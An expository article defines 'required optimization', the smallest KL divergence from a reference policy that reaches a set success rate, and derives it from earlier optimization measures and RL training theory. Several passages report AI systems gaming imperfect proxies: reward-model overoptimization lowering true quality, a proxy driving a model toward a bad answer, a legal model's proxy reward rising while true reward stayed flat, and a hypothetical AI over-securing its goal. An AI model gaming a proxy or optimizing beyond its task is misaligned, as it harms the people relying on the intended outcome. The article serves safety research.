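# Defining the optimization a task requires as the smallest divergence that reaches a success threshold

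## Policies, success rates and KL divergence

Required optimization is a proposed measure of how much an agent's behaviour must change for the agent to succeed at a task often enough. It depends on a reference policy, which is an existing way of behaving, and a success rate chosen in advance. The required optimization is the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy to any policy that reaches that rate. KL divergence is a quantity from information theory, measured in bits or nats. Researchers in measures of optimization, information theory and language model training have each contributed parts of this idea, but they have not agreed on a standard definition.

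Most of the interest in this definition comes from AI safety. Hard training against an imperfect measure of success can produce behaviour that scores well but does little good. People who worry about this want to know how much of the training the task needed and how much was excess.

### Policies and success rates

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action or output in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far, and the output is the next token (a word or a piece of one). A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at a task. When a chatbot answers a single question, the trajectory is just the question and the answer, but trajectories can be much longer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent inside a company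 whose outcomes include future requests, incoming data and the logs of every test. In the paper's formal set-up, the probability ρ(o | π) of each outcome o depends on both the policy π and the environment ρ.

Suppose a language model attempts a hard mathematics problem and a checker marks each solution right or wrong. The success event is the set of trajectories that the checker accepts. If the model currently solves the problem in 1% of attempts and its developers want it to succeed in 90%, the current model is the reference policy, π₀. Its base success rate, p₀, is 0.01, and the success threshold, τ, is 0.90.

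We choose both the threshold and the reference. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference in language-model training is most often a model that has already learned to follow instructions, but it can also be an earlier checkpoint from the same training run. The two would probably solve the problem at different rates, so p₀ depends on the reference as well as the task.

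Many policies would reach the 90% threshold. One repeats a single memorised correct solution every time. Another writes solutions as varied as before, but far fewer of them are wrong. A third solves the problem but has also switched to French, which does not help it succeed. The success rate does not distinguish these policies, so the definition also needs to measure how much else about the behaviour has changed.

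### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares a new probability distribution P with an old one Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

For each outcome x, take the ratio of its new probability to its old one, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average the results, weighting each outcome by how often the new distribution produces it. The answer is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the running example, with only two outcomes to consider, the sum has two terms:

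| Outcome | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Log₂ of ratio | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.01 | 0.90 | 90 | 6.49 | +5.84 |
| Failure | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.101 | −3.31 | −0.33 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | | 5.51 |

The base of the logarithm only sets the unit, which is bits for base 2 and nats for base e. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so a divergence of 5.51 bits equals 3.82 nats.

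This calculation uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. The divergence between the two models' full text can be larger, as it would be for the model that switched to French, but it cannot be smaller. For a pass-or-fail task like this one, the required optimization equals this lower bound of 5.51 bits. To estimate the divergence over full text, engineers sample answers from the new model, add up the log-probabilities that each model gives to the tokens in those answers, and take the difference. Lambert describes this as the usual implementation and notes that the common name "KL distance" is colloquial, because the quantity lacks the formal properties of a distance.

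Most obviously, KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the two columns of probabilities in the table, so that the model falls from 90% to 1%, changes the divergence from 5.51 bits to 3.21. The MIT lecture notes *Information measures* (2016) give a more extreme example, with one fair coin and one that always lands heads. The divergence of the always-heads coin from the fair coin is exactly 1 bit, because heads has become twice as likely and nothing else ever happens. The divergence of the fair coin from the always-heads coin is infinite, because the fair coin sometimes lands tails and the always-heads coin never does. A single tail proves that the coin being tossed is not the always-heads one, but a long run of heads only makes it more likely that it is.

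The divergence between policies is also infinite if the new policy does something, even rarely, to which the reference gives probability zero, because the formula then divides by zero. So if the reference never solves the problem (p₀ = 0), no policy with finite divergence can reach a success threshold above zero. A language model normally gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so exact zeros mostly come from sampling rules that cut off unlikely tokens. Very small probabilities are common, though, and they make the divergence large.

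Required optimization uses the KL divergence with the new policy as the first argument, so it averages over the new policy's samples. Training mostly uses the same order, and Lambert explains that this makes the penalty large wherever the new model puts substantial probability on text that is unlikely under the reference. The opposite order penalises the new model for abandoning things the reference used to do. The first order seems the natural one for measuring how much a policy had to change to do something new, and it can also be interpreted simply in terms of selection.

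### Selection and bits

A marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. After someone tips the box onto its side and shakes it, the marble is equally likely to be in any of the 4 slots along the bottom edge. The number of possible slots has halved twice, which is two bits of optimization. The KL formula gives the same result, because the probability of each remaining slot has risen from 1/16 to 1/4, a ratio of 4, and the base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2.

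Selection from a policy works the same way. If the model attempts the problem 10,000 times and we keep only the 100 or so correct solutions, these form a new distribution in which every correct solution is 100 times as likely as before and every wrong one has probability zero. The divergence is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. The filter only discards samples and teaches the model nothing, but the result is still a policy, with a success rate of 100%. Since the developers asked for 90%, they could keep some of the failures and have a smaller divergence.

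Filtering also keeps the correct solutions in the same proportions. If the original model proved the result by induction twice as often as by contradiction, the filtered policy does too.

### Optimization beyond what the task needs

The Alignment Forum entry *soft optimizer*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a thought experiment in which a powerful AI is asked to paint one car pink, in the hope that it will then stop. Giving the AI a goal that one pink car fully satisfies doesn't ensure this, because the world is uncertain. A plan that works with probability 0.9999 beats one that works with probability 0.999, and using more resources may always raise the probability further. A success threshold of 0.95 is better because it permits the AI to stop early, but it doesn't oblige the AI to stop, since a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also meets it. The threshold defines what is enough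 without limiting how much further the agent optimizes. Measuring that excess requires a number for how much optimization is enough to reach the threshold.

Whether the excess matters depends on what the agent is optimizing. In practice this is nearly always a proxy, a measure of success used in place of what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because human judgements are expensive, and trained other reward models to imitate its preferences. They then optimized language models against these proxies. As the KL divergence from the initial policy grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the curve was close to d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β are fitted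 constants. By that formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is lost at twice that d, which is four times the divergence. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a proxy that looks sound but fails in this way. A model gives two reasonable answers 49% of the time each and a third, bad answer 2% of the time. The proxy is a weighted mix of 60% real acceptability and 40% a spurious feature. It tracks quality well enough on the model's ordinary outputs because the bad answer is rare. But the bad answer has the highest proxy score, so hard optimization makes the model give it nearly always. Moving all the probability to that answer takes log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits. The mathematics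 problem needed almost exactly as many, so one cannot tell a useful change from a harmful one by the number of bits alone.

Optimization beyond the minimum is not always harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results in which the effect of further selection depends on how often the true goal and the proxy's error take extreme values. If extreme values are more common in the true goal than in the error, selecting hard on the proxy keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, further selection stops helping, and in the worst case it lowers the true goal. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports something like the second case in the training of a legal reasoning model, where the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero. Because the true reward had no peak to overshoot, stopping earlier would have saved effort without improving quality.

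Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy for good outcomes causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Their main theorem makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, and they relax it only partly. They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to a safe starting distribution, even a proxy with very little information can improve on that starting point. This result establishes that some such level of restraint exists for some proxy. It doesn't establish whether the restrained agent can still do a particular job, which a measure of required optimization might help determine.

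Suppose one knew how much divergence a proxy could safely bear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit of roughly this kind for a proxy that has learned from M comparisons between pairs of answers. In their model true rewards follow a normal distribution with spread σ, and a policy within K nats of the reference can gain at most

σ √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

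where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, a larger divergence cannot raise the limit, because the comparisons do not contain the information to support a larger gain. The useful budget grows slowly: ten times as many comparisons add about 2.3 nats. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best true reward grew with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts, though for the smallest proxy model plain log M fitted almost equally well.

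A limit like this sets the maximum useful divergence, and a task's required optimization sets the minimum. The mathematics problem needs 3.82 nats. If the proxy remains useful up to 6 nats, the developers have room to reach the success threshold. If it remains useful only up to 2, they need a better proxy or a better starting model, and a better training algorithm won't help. The two figures are comparable only if they use the same reference policy and the same prompts.

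Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between different methods. They found that reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model step by step towards higher reward, produced far more divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect. Some changes to a policy, like the switch to French, add divergence without affecting either the proxy or the true reward, while a very small change in the right place can alter behaviour greatly. This is a serious objection to treating a trained model's divergence as a measure of how hard it has optimized. The objection is weaker for the minimum, which by construction leaves out changes that do nothing for success. It applies fully to slack, the difference between the divergence a policy has and the divergence the task required.

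The minimum divergence might not be well defined. Perhaps no policy reaches the threshold at a finite divergence, or perhaps the answer changes with what counts as a policy. Even a well-defined minimum is of little use if nobody can estimate it, and estimation looks hard when the reference policy almost never succeeds. Every figure above also depends on the chosen reference, so it matters whether another reasonable choice would change the answer by a fraction of a bit or by hundreds of bits.

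## Where the definition comes from: the least change that does as well

Required optimization combines two earlier ideas. Biologists and writers on AI had each scored a result by how unlikely it would have been by default. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant later suggested crediting an agent only with the smallest change that would have done as well.

### Scoring a result by its improbability

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from an ordering of outcomes from worse to better and some measure of how large each part of the space of outcomes is. Take the outcome the agent achieved, find every outcome at least as good, and work out what share of the space they fill. The optimization power is the base-2 logarithm of one over that share:

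OP(x) = −log₂ P( an outcome at least as good as x )

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives the example of achieving the second-best outcome out of eight. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is a quarter and the score is 2 bits. The paper also replaces counting with a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. A score of 2 bits then means that an outcome at least this good had a one in four chance under the default distribution.

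The default distribution has the same role as the reference policy. For the mathematics problem, a correct solution scores 6.64 bits, the same as filtering out every wrong answer. A wrong answer scores zero, since every answer is at least as good as a wrong one. To score a whole policy, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel average over its outcomes, so a model that succeeds 90% of the time gets 0.9 × 6.64, or 5.98 bits. That is slightly more than the 5.51 bits of required optimization. The original model also gets a small positive score, 0.07 bits, even though nobody has optimized it.

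Several early commenters objected that the measure left out how hard the agent had to work. One compared a landscape with a single hill to a landscape with many. If the spaces are the same size and the highest points equally rare, reaching the highest point scores the same in both, although a climber who only walks uphill will reach it in the first and probably get stuck in the second. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, which depends on the method of search, since a problem that stumps one mind may be trivial for another. A program could already play provably correct checkers by then, and Yudkowsky thought the commenter's argument oddly implied that checkers requires no optimization power. Another commenter complained that the formula did not include the number of trials.

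I think Yudkowsky's distinction is sound, but it limits what we can learn from any measure of this kind. Required optimization is also a distance between ways of behaving, so it doesn't include the computation needed to find the new policy. Two tasks that need 5.51 bits each could differ enormously in how much computation training takes.

A separate objection is to Yudkowsky's suggestion that a high score is strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter pointed out that this is the mistake people make with p-values, using the probability of a result at least this extreme instead of the probability of the result itself. If we know that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result counts against there being an optimizer, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. This objection seems right to me, but it applies to detecting optimizers, not to measuring how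 much a known policy must change to pass a known test.

### The same formula in biology

The molecular biologist Jack Szostak had introduced nearly the same quantity in 2003, under the name functional information, to describe RNA molecules. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, extended it to other systems. They choose a function, such as binding to a target molecule, and a degree of function E, such as how tightly the molecule binds. If F(E) is the fraction of all possible configurations that do at least that well, the functional information is

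I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

One of their examples is a ten-letter message reporting a fire at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. They guess that around 1,000 sequences, such as FIREONMAIN and some misspellings, would bring the fire department quickly to roughly the right place. There are 26¹⁰ (about 141 trillion) ten-letter sequences, so the message carries about 37 bits of functional information. If only one exact sequence worked, it would carry 47 bits, the maximum for ten letters. The figure would be zero if every sequence worked and undefined if none did. The last case corresponds to a reference policy that never succeeds.

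In these terms, functional information is the optimization required for a 100% success rate when all configurations are equally probable under the reference. Hazen and colleagues note that the formula extends to unequal probabilities, and a language model would need that extension.

The biological work also shows how the number can grow as the standard rises. Hazen and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of RNA molecules that bind GTP, a small molecule found in cells. Binding ten times as tightly took about 10 more bits, which means that such molecules were about a thousand times rarer. The growth need not be smooth. Hazen and colleagues also generated 10 million random programs in Avida, a platform for artificial life, and counted how many times each program performed a particular logical operation. The plot of functional information against that count had gaps, and two of these, just above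 48 and just above 58 operations, appeared every time they repeated the experiment with programs of the same length. They suggest that the programs fall into separate families of solutions, each with its own maximum count. When the standard exceeds a family's maximum, no program in that family qualifies. A small change in the standard could therefore greatly change the optimization a task requires.

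Nobody can compute the number for most systems of interest. In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) propose a law of nature that functional information increases whenever selection for a function acts on many different configurations. But they concede that calculating functional information is not feasible for most complex evolving systems, because it requires knowing how well every possible configuration performs. Yudkowsky had made a similar concession about optimization power, which he regarded as a gold standard for thinking about practical methods.

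### What a measure of optimization should satisfy

Both formulas use only the ranking of outcomes and ignore how much better one is than another, which can give strange results. *Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives an example with three outcomes that are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An agent that always gets the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3. An agent that gets the best outcome half the time and the worst half the time has an expected utility of 2, but Yudkowsky's measure gives this second agent the higher score, 0.79 bits against 0.58.

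They had already tried to fix this by measuring the share of the default expected utility, counted upwards from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But adding a terrible outcome that never happens can push that score towards zero. Nearly all the utility then comes from avoiding the terrible outcome, which the default avoids anyway, and the agent gets almost no credit for anything else. They also considered a method by John Wentworth that converts utilities into probabilities, so that maximizing expected utility becomes the same as minimizing a quantity in bits. But a bit in that method is just a unit of utility, so doubling all the utilities, which doesn't change the agent's preferences, doubles the number of bits.

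After these failures, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed six formal conditions that a measure should meet. The measure should take a default distribution p, the distribution pₐ that results from the agent's action, and a utility function u. The table gives their verdicts on three proposals. Alex Altair's 2012 proposal, adapted to this setting, divides the gain in expected utility by the absolute value of the default expected utility.

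| Condition | What it demands | Yudkowsky | Altair | Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Small changes in p, pₐ or u change the score only slightly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Invariance under positive scaling | Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invariance under translation | Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
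| Zero for unchanged expected utility | An action that leaves expected utility as it was scores zero | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strict monotonicity | Higher expected utility always scores higher | No | Yes | Yes |
| Convex-linearity | A random mixture of two actions scores the weighted average of their scores | Yes | Yes | No |

The two invariance conditions are included because standard utility theory leaves a utility function's scale and zero point arbitrary. Convex-linearity comes from the analogy with information theory, where Shannon's entropy is an average of the information in individual outcomes. A convex-linear measure is likewise an average of scores for individual outcomes. A seventh, informal condition is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird", and in particular that it should not simply be expected utility.

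They then proved that the first six conditions together come very close to violating the seventh. By convex-linearity, the score is the average under pₐ of some number f(x) attached to each outcome x. By strict monotonicity, f must rank all probability distributions exactly as u does. A standard theorem about utility functions says that two functions that agree on every such ranking can differ only in scale and zero point, so f is u stretched by a positive factor and shifted. The zero condition settles the shift. What remains is

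OP = c · ( expected utility under pₐ − expected utility under p )

where c is a positive number that can depend on the default and on the preferences but not on the action. For the mathematics problem, with success worth 1 and failure worth 0, the score is c times the rise in the success rate.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call this "moderately strong evidence" that no measure can meet all seven conditions, which seems fair. The factor c might depend on the default in some subtle and interesting way. But for any one default, the score must rise linearly with expected utility, which rules out KL divergence.

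### Garrabrant's proposal

Garrabrant's suggestion was to give up convex-linearity. It begins with a measure of disturbance, meaning how much an action changes the world regardless of whether anyone wants the change. The optimization an agent has done is then the least disturbance that would achieve a result at least as good as the agent's. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, this is

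OP = min D( p ‖ p′ ), over all p′ with expected utility at least that of pₐ

An agent gets little credit if it barely disturbs the default. It may get more if it disturbs the default a great deal, but not if some p′ much closer to the default would have been just as good, because then most of the disturbance was what MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call "wasted motion".

The model that learned to solve the mathematics problem also switched to French. A model that solves it equally often and still writes in English does just as well with less disturbance, so both get the same credit and the French is wasted motion. Suppose the original model wrote in French once in every 1,024 attempts, whether or not it got the answer right. In the order of divergence that required optimization uses, always writing in French adds log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, to the 5.51 bits needed for the success rate. The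 applied optimization is therefore 15.51 bits and the slack is 10. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel do not define a separate quantity for wasted motion, but the obvious way to measure it is to subtract the least disturbance from the actual disturbance, and slack is a subtraction of this kind.

Garrabrant compares the agent with other ways of doing at least as well as it did, whereas required optimization compares it with ways of reaching a success threshold set beforehand. Suppose a model solves the problem in 99.99% of attempts and has changed in no other respect. Nothing closer to the original model does as well, so none of its motion is wasted in Garrabrant's sense. But the developers asked for only 90%. Reaching 99.99% takes 6.64 bits, which is 1.13 bits more than reaching 90% takes, so the model has 1.13 bits of slack.

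One example is the AI that paints one car pink and then keeps spending resources to make more certain of it. Under Garrabrant's proposal, the extra certainty counts as optimization because the result is better. A fixed threshold is the right choice for finding out whether the AI did more than the job needed. It also makes the minimum a fact about the task and the reference policy, so one could in principle work it out before any agent has tried the task. But somebody has to choose the threshold, and the slack depends on that choice.

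Garrabrant's formula also puts the default distribution first, while required optimization puts the new policy first. The order changes the answer because KL divergence is not symmetric. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give no argument for their order and say that other measures of disturbance are possible, so reversing it seems compatible with the idea. Their minimum also ranges over every distribution of outcomes, including any that no available action could produce.

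Garrabrant's formula gives zero whenever the agent makes things worse. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel therefore subtract a second term, the least disturbance that would make the result as good as the default again. They intend this for accidental damage, and suggest a different term for an agent deliberately trying to make things worse. Required optimization has no negative part, and is zero if the reference policy already meets the threshold.

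### Difficulty or desirability

One commenter on *Optimisation Measures* doubted that the score should follow expected utility. Suppose someone who wants to maximize income can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. Under strict monotonicity, the job involves more optimization. But getting away with a robbery seems much harder than getting a menial job, so why should the robbery score lower?

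The reply granted that it would be very reasonable to measure how difficult a state of affairs is to achieve instead of how desirable it is. It defended measuring desirability on the grounds that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization. If someone neither enjoys robbing banks nor makes much money from it, their ability to do it is not so impressive. The reply also suggested, as an afterthought, that how good a result someone gets is a rough guide to how many options they had. Difficulty isn't a guide to this, because people don't usually aim for it.

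I don't think one has to choose. In required optimization, the success event specifies what someone wants, and the reference policy determines how hard it is to get. If the task is to carry out a robbery and escape, most people probably need many bits of optimization to succeed. If the task is to earn at least as much as a menial job pays, the robbery earns too little to succeed, however large a disturbance it causes. Garrabrant's measure treats the example in much the same way. The robbery may be a large disturbance, but it scores low if a much smaller change would have brought in as much money.

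### Giving up convex-linearity

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel describe the loss of convex-linearity as having a notion of entropy without a notion of information. The measure scores a whole distribution, but that score doesn't break down into scores for individual outcomes. They add that this is probably fine for anyone who never liked the analogy.

Suppose the developers toss a fair coin before each attempt, using the trained model on heads and the original on tails. The combined policy succeeds 45.5% of the time. Yudkowsky's measure gives it 3.02 bits, halfway between the two models' scores. The required optimization for a 45.5% success rate is 2.04 bits, well under half of the 5.51 bits needed for 90%. Each additional percentage point requires more optimization than the last, so a measure that averages over single attempts, as Yudkowsky's does, can't reproduce these values.

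A commenter asked whether there was an alternative to dropping the condition, and whether dropping it would leave too many possible measures. One reply was that invariance certainly had to stay, while the zero condition and strict monotonicity could probably go, but that choosing a replacement would require an argument about the measure's purpose. Another option was to require only convexity, which means that a mixture never scores more than the weighted average. This would make the measure something like the expectations in infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory that uses sets of probability distributions instead of single ones. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had not looked into this option. The main part of Garrabrant's measure already meets this weaker condition, because KL divergence is convex. Required optimization is also convex as a function of the success threshold.

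The loss seems small for required optimization, because it measures how far a policy must move and a policy is a distribution. The loss would be serious for someone who wanted to measure how many bits of optimization went into a single finished proof.

### Orderings or utilities

Altair raised a more basic doubt in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Altair sees optimization as just a system's state moving up an ordering, and thinks utilities belong to agents, which are a special kind of optimizer. An agent has to choose between gambles, so it needs numbers for how much better each state is. For example, if five states run from A, the worst, to E, the best, the ordering alone doesn't determine whether a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D is better than a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. Altair thinks natural selection and gradient descent don't have to weigh gambles,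 because natural selection produces mutations, some of which die out, and gradient descent moves in whichever direction lowers a number.

One commenter accepted that, if this is right, Yudkowsky's neglect of utilities is not such a big fault. Another doubted that the distinction was so clear. If a ball rolls into a large hole ten times as often as into a small one, that might justify putting weights on the holes, although the commenter admitted that it is a bit circular to infer the weights from the system's behaviour and then use them to measure how well it optimizes. Yudkowsky had allowed for both approaches in his original post. One can score the final outcome using only a preference ordering or, given a utility function and knowledge of a plan's likely consequences, ask how improbably high the plan's expected utility is among all possible plans.

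The disagreement matters a lot for tasks with many grades of success, as the example with utilities of 0, 3 and 4 shows. It disappears when the only outcomes are pass and fail, because any utility function that puts passing above failing ranks policies by their success rate, and so does the ordering of outcomes alone.

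## The minimum for a task that is passed or failed

When a task is either passed or failed, the required optimization depends only on the base success rate p₀ and the success threshold τ. To derive it, we separate the change in how often a policy succeeds from every other change in its behaviour, then set the other changes to zero.

### Splitting the divergence by outcome

Let π be any new policy for the mathematics problem, and let q be its success rate. We can imagine drawing an answer from π in two stages. The first stage settles whether the answer is right, which has probability q, and the second picks a particular answer from the right ones or from the wrong ones. The same two stages describe the reference policy, with p₀ in place of q. The chain rule for KL divergence then adds up the divergence from each stage:

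D(π‖π₀) = d(q‖p₀) + q · D_right + (1 − q) · D_wrong

The first term is the pass-or-fail part:

d(q‖p₀) = q log(q/p₀) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p₀))

D_right compares the two policies on right answers alone, after rescaling each policy's probabilities for those answers to add up to 1. D_wrong does the same for wrong answers. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (Song and Zhu, 2026) uses this split for agents whose many possible responses fall into a few classes, such as one for each test the agent could run next, when the reward depends only on the class.

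For the model that switched to French, the pass-or-fail part is 5.51 bits, and D_right and D_wrong both equal the 10 bits of slack. Suppose instead that a model always repeats one memorised solution, which made up a thousandth of the reference's right answers. D_right is then 9.97 bits, and the pass-or-fail part is 6.64 bits because the model never fails. The total is 16.61 bits, or log₂ 100,000, because the reference wrote that exact solution once in 100,000 attempts.

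None of the three terms can be negative, and the last two have no effect on the success rate. We can therefore set both to zero by keeping the right answers in their old proportions to one another, and the wrong answers in theirs. That leaves d(q‖p₀), which we want to make as small as possible while keeping q at or above τ. Its slope is the log-odds of q minus the log-odds of p₀, where the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The slope is positive whenever q exceeds p₀, so any success beyond the threshold adds divergence, and the best choice is q = τ. For a threshold above the base success rate, then,

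required optimization = τ log(τ/p₀) + (1 − τ) log((1 − τ)/(1 − p₀))

The policy with this divergence multiplies the probability of every right answer by τ/p₀ and of every wrong answer by (1 − τ)/(1 − p₀). For the mathematics problem, these factors are 90 and 0.101. Wrong answers become rarer, but their probabilities relative to one another stay the same. If half of the old model's wrong answers contained a dropped minus sign, half of the new model's wrong answers will too.

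Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the same formula and calls it the "divergence cost" of a target success rate.

### The size of the minimum, in both directions

The table gives the minimum for several thresholds when the base success rate is 1%. It also gives the minimum with the two distributions in the opposite order, D(π₀‖π).

| Success threshold | Required optimization (bits) | Minimum in the opposite order (bits) |
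|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.33 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 5.51 | 3.21 |
| 99% | 6.50 | 6.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.63 | 9.79 |
| 100% | 6.64 | infinite |

Each extra percentage point of success needs more divergence than the one before. An extra point takes about 0.07 bits at a threshold of 50% and about 0.13 bits at 99%. This rate grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, but slowly enough that the total divergence stays finite. At 100% the formula reduces to log(1/p₀), the divergence from discarding every wrong answer.

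When p₀ is small, the minimum is approximately τ log(1/p₀) minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability τ. In the running example, that is 5.98 − 0.47 = 5.51 bits. The average score under Yudkowsky's measure is 5.98 bits. KL divergence is lower because it accounts for the remaining failures.

The opposite order is the one in Garrabrant's formula. The chain rule splits that divergence in the same way, with weights p₀ and 1 − p₀, so the same policy minimizes it. Only the amount is different:

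p₀ log(p₀/τ) + (1 − p₀) log((1 − p₀)/(1 − τ))

This version depends mainly on how rare failure becomes under the new policy, whereas required optimization depends mainly on how rare success was under the reference policy. Suppose the reference solves the problem once in a million attempts instead of once in a hundred. The required optimization for a 90% success rate rises from 5.51 bits to 17.47, but this version rises only from 3.21 bits to 3.32. It would still be 3.32 bits if the reference never solved the problem. Two considerations favour putting the new policy first: a measure of what a task requires should distinguish a fairly hard problem from an impossible one, and it should not become infinite merely because the required success rate is 100%.

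### The I-projection

Information theorists call the minimizing policy the I-projection of the reference onto the set of policies that reach the threshold. As in ordinary geometry, the projection is the nearest point in the set, but with KL divergence in place of distance. Dymetman traces the idea to a 1975 paper by the mathematician Imre Csiszár.

A version of Pythagoras's theorem holds too, with divergences where the original has squared lengths. Write π* for the minimizing policy. Every policy π that succeeds at exactly the rate τ satisfies

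D(π‖π₀) = D(π‖π*) + D(π*‖π₀)

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives this theorem and several related results from one identity and the fact that KL divergence is never negative. The theorem implies that only one policy reaches the minimum, because any other policy with the same success rate has a divergence equal to the minimum plus a positive amount. For the memorised solution, with the threshold at 100%, the minimum is 6.64 bits and the added amount is 9.97 bits.

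### Training with a KL penalty

Developers rarely fix a success rate and search for the smallest change that reaches it. They more often reward the model for success and subtract a penalty for divergence from the reference. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the quantity to maximize is

q − β · D(π‖π₀)

where β is the penalty weight. The two methods have the same solutions. For any given success rate, D_right and D_wrong can only lower this quantity, so the best policy has neither. What remains is q − β · d(q‖p₀), and this peaks where one more unit of success is worth exactly the extra penalty. Since the slope of d is a difference in log-odds, the peak satisfies, in natural logarithms,

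log( q/(1 − q) ) = log( p₀/(1 − p₀) ) + 1/β

Ideal training raises the log-odds of success by one divided by the penalty weight. Going from a 1% success rate to 90% means raising the odds from 1/99 to 9, a factor of 891. The natural logarithm of 891 is 6.79, so the penalty weight is 1/6.79, or 0.147. Ideal training with that weight gives the same result as finding the smallest change that reaches a 90% success rate.

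The success rate that a given weight produces depends on the base rate. A weight of 0.147 would raise the success rate on a problem from 10% to 99%, but from 0.1% to only 47%. Dymetman calculates the weight needed to reach 90%, which is about 0.23 from a base rate of 10% and about 0.45 from a base rate of 50%. Dymetman therefore recommends stating a target success rate, since a rate such as 90% means the same thing for any base model. This is also a good reason to define required optimization with a threshold instead of a penalty.

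Shifts in log-odds add up over training. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives this for step-by-step updates with right-or-wrong rewards. Song and Zhu give a version for training in rounds, where each round's penalty is relative to the policy from the previous round. If every round reaches its ideal result, m rounds at weight β are equivalent to one round at weight β/m. Eight rounds at a weight of 1.18 would raise the success rate on the mathematics problem from 1% to 90%.

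Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO adjusts rewards using the mean and spread of earlier rewards, so its success rate doesn't follow the simple formula above. Mroueh proves that the rate converges to a fixed point that depends on the base rate and the penalty weight and is always above the base rate. Because the reward still has only two values, the ideal policy is again a reweighting of right answers against wrong ones, and is therefore the smallest change that achieves its success rate.

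Sometimes one success in several attempts is enough. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) replaces the success rate in the penalized objective with the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. The best policy is still unique, but the equation for its success rate has that rate on both sides and must be solved numerically. With a threshold, the required success rate can be calculated directly. For example, a 90% chance of at least one success in ten attempts requires a 20.6% success rate on each, and reaching this from 1% takes 0.65 bits per attempt.

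Trading reward against divergence is older than language models. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, start from three axioms: utilities are real numbers, they add up across joint events, and more probable events have higher utility. They prove that utility must then be a logarithm of probability, up to scale and a constant, and derive a rule that balances a target utility against a penalty for deviating from a reference distribution. They intend the penalty to represent the resources a decision uses up. Required optimization uses only their mathematics, because it doesn't count the computation needed to find a policy.

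### How closely real training follows the ideal

If training raised the log-odds of success by the same amount on every problem, two problems with the same base success rate would end up with the same success rate. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. In one comparison, the base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model, ProRL-1.5B, solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. The same difference appeared in each half of the trained model's attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

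Yang connects these differences to the wrong answers. Suppose training also sharpens the reference, making its likely answers more likely whether or not they are right. The formula for the log-odds then gains a term that depends on how concentrated the right and wrong answers are. If most of the wrong answers are the same mistake, sharpening reinforces that mistake. Yang found roughly this kind of collapse on 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve, where the trained model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. The minimizing policy does not make such changes, since it keeps the wrong answers in the same proportions to one another as in the reference.

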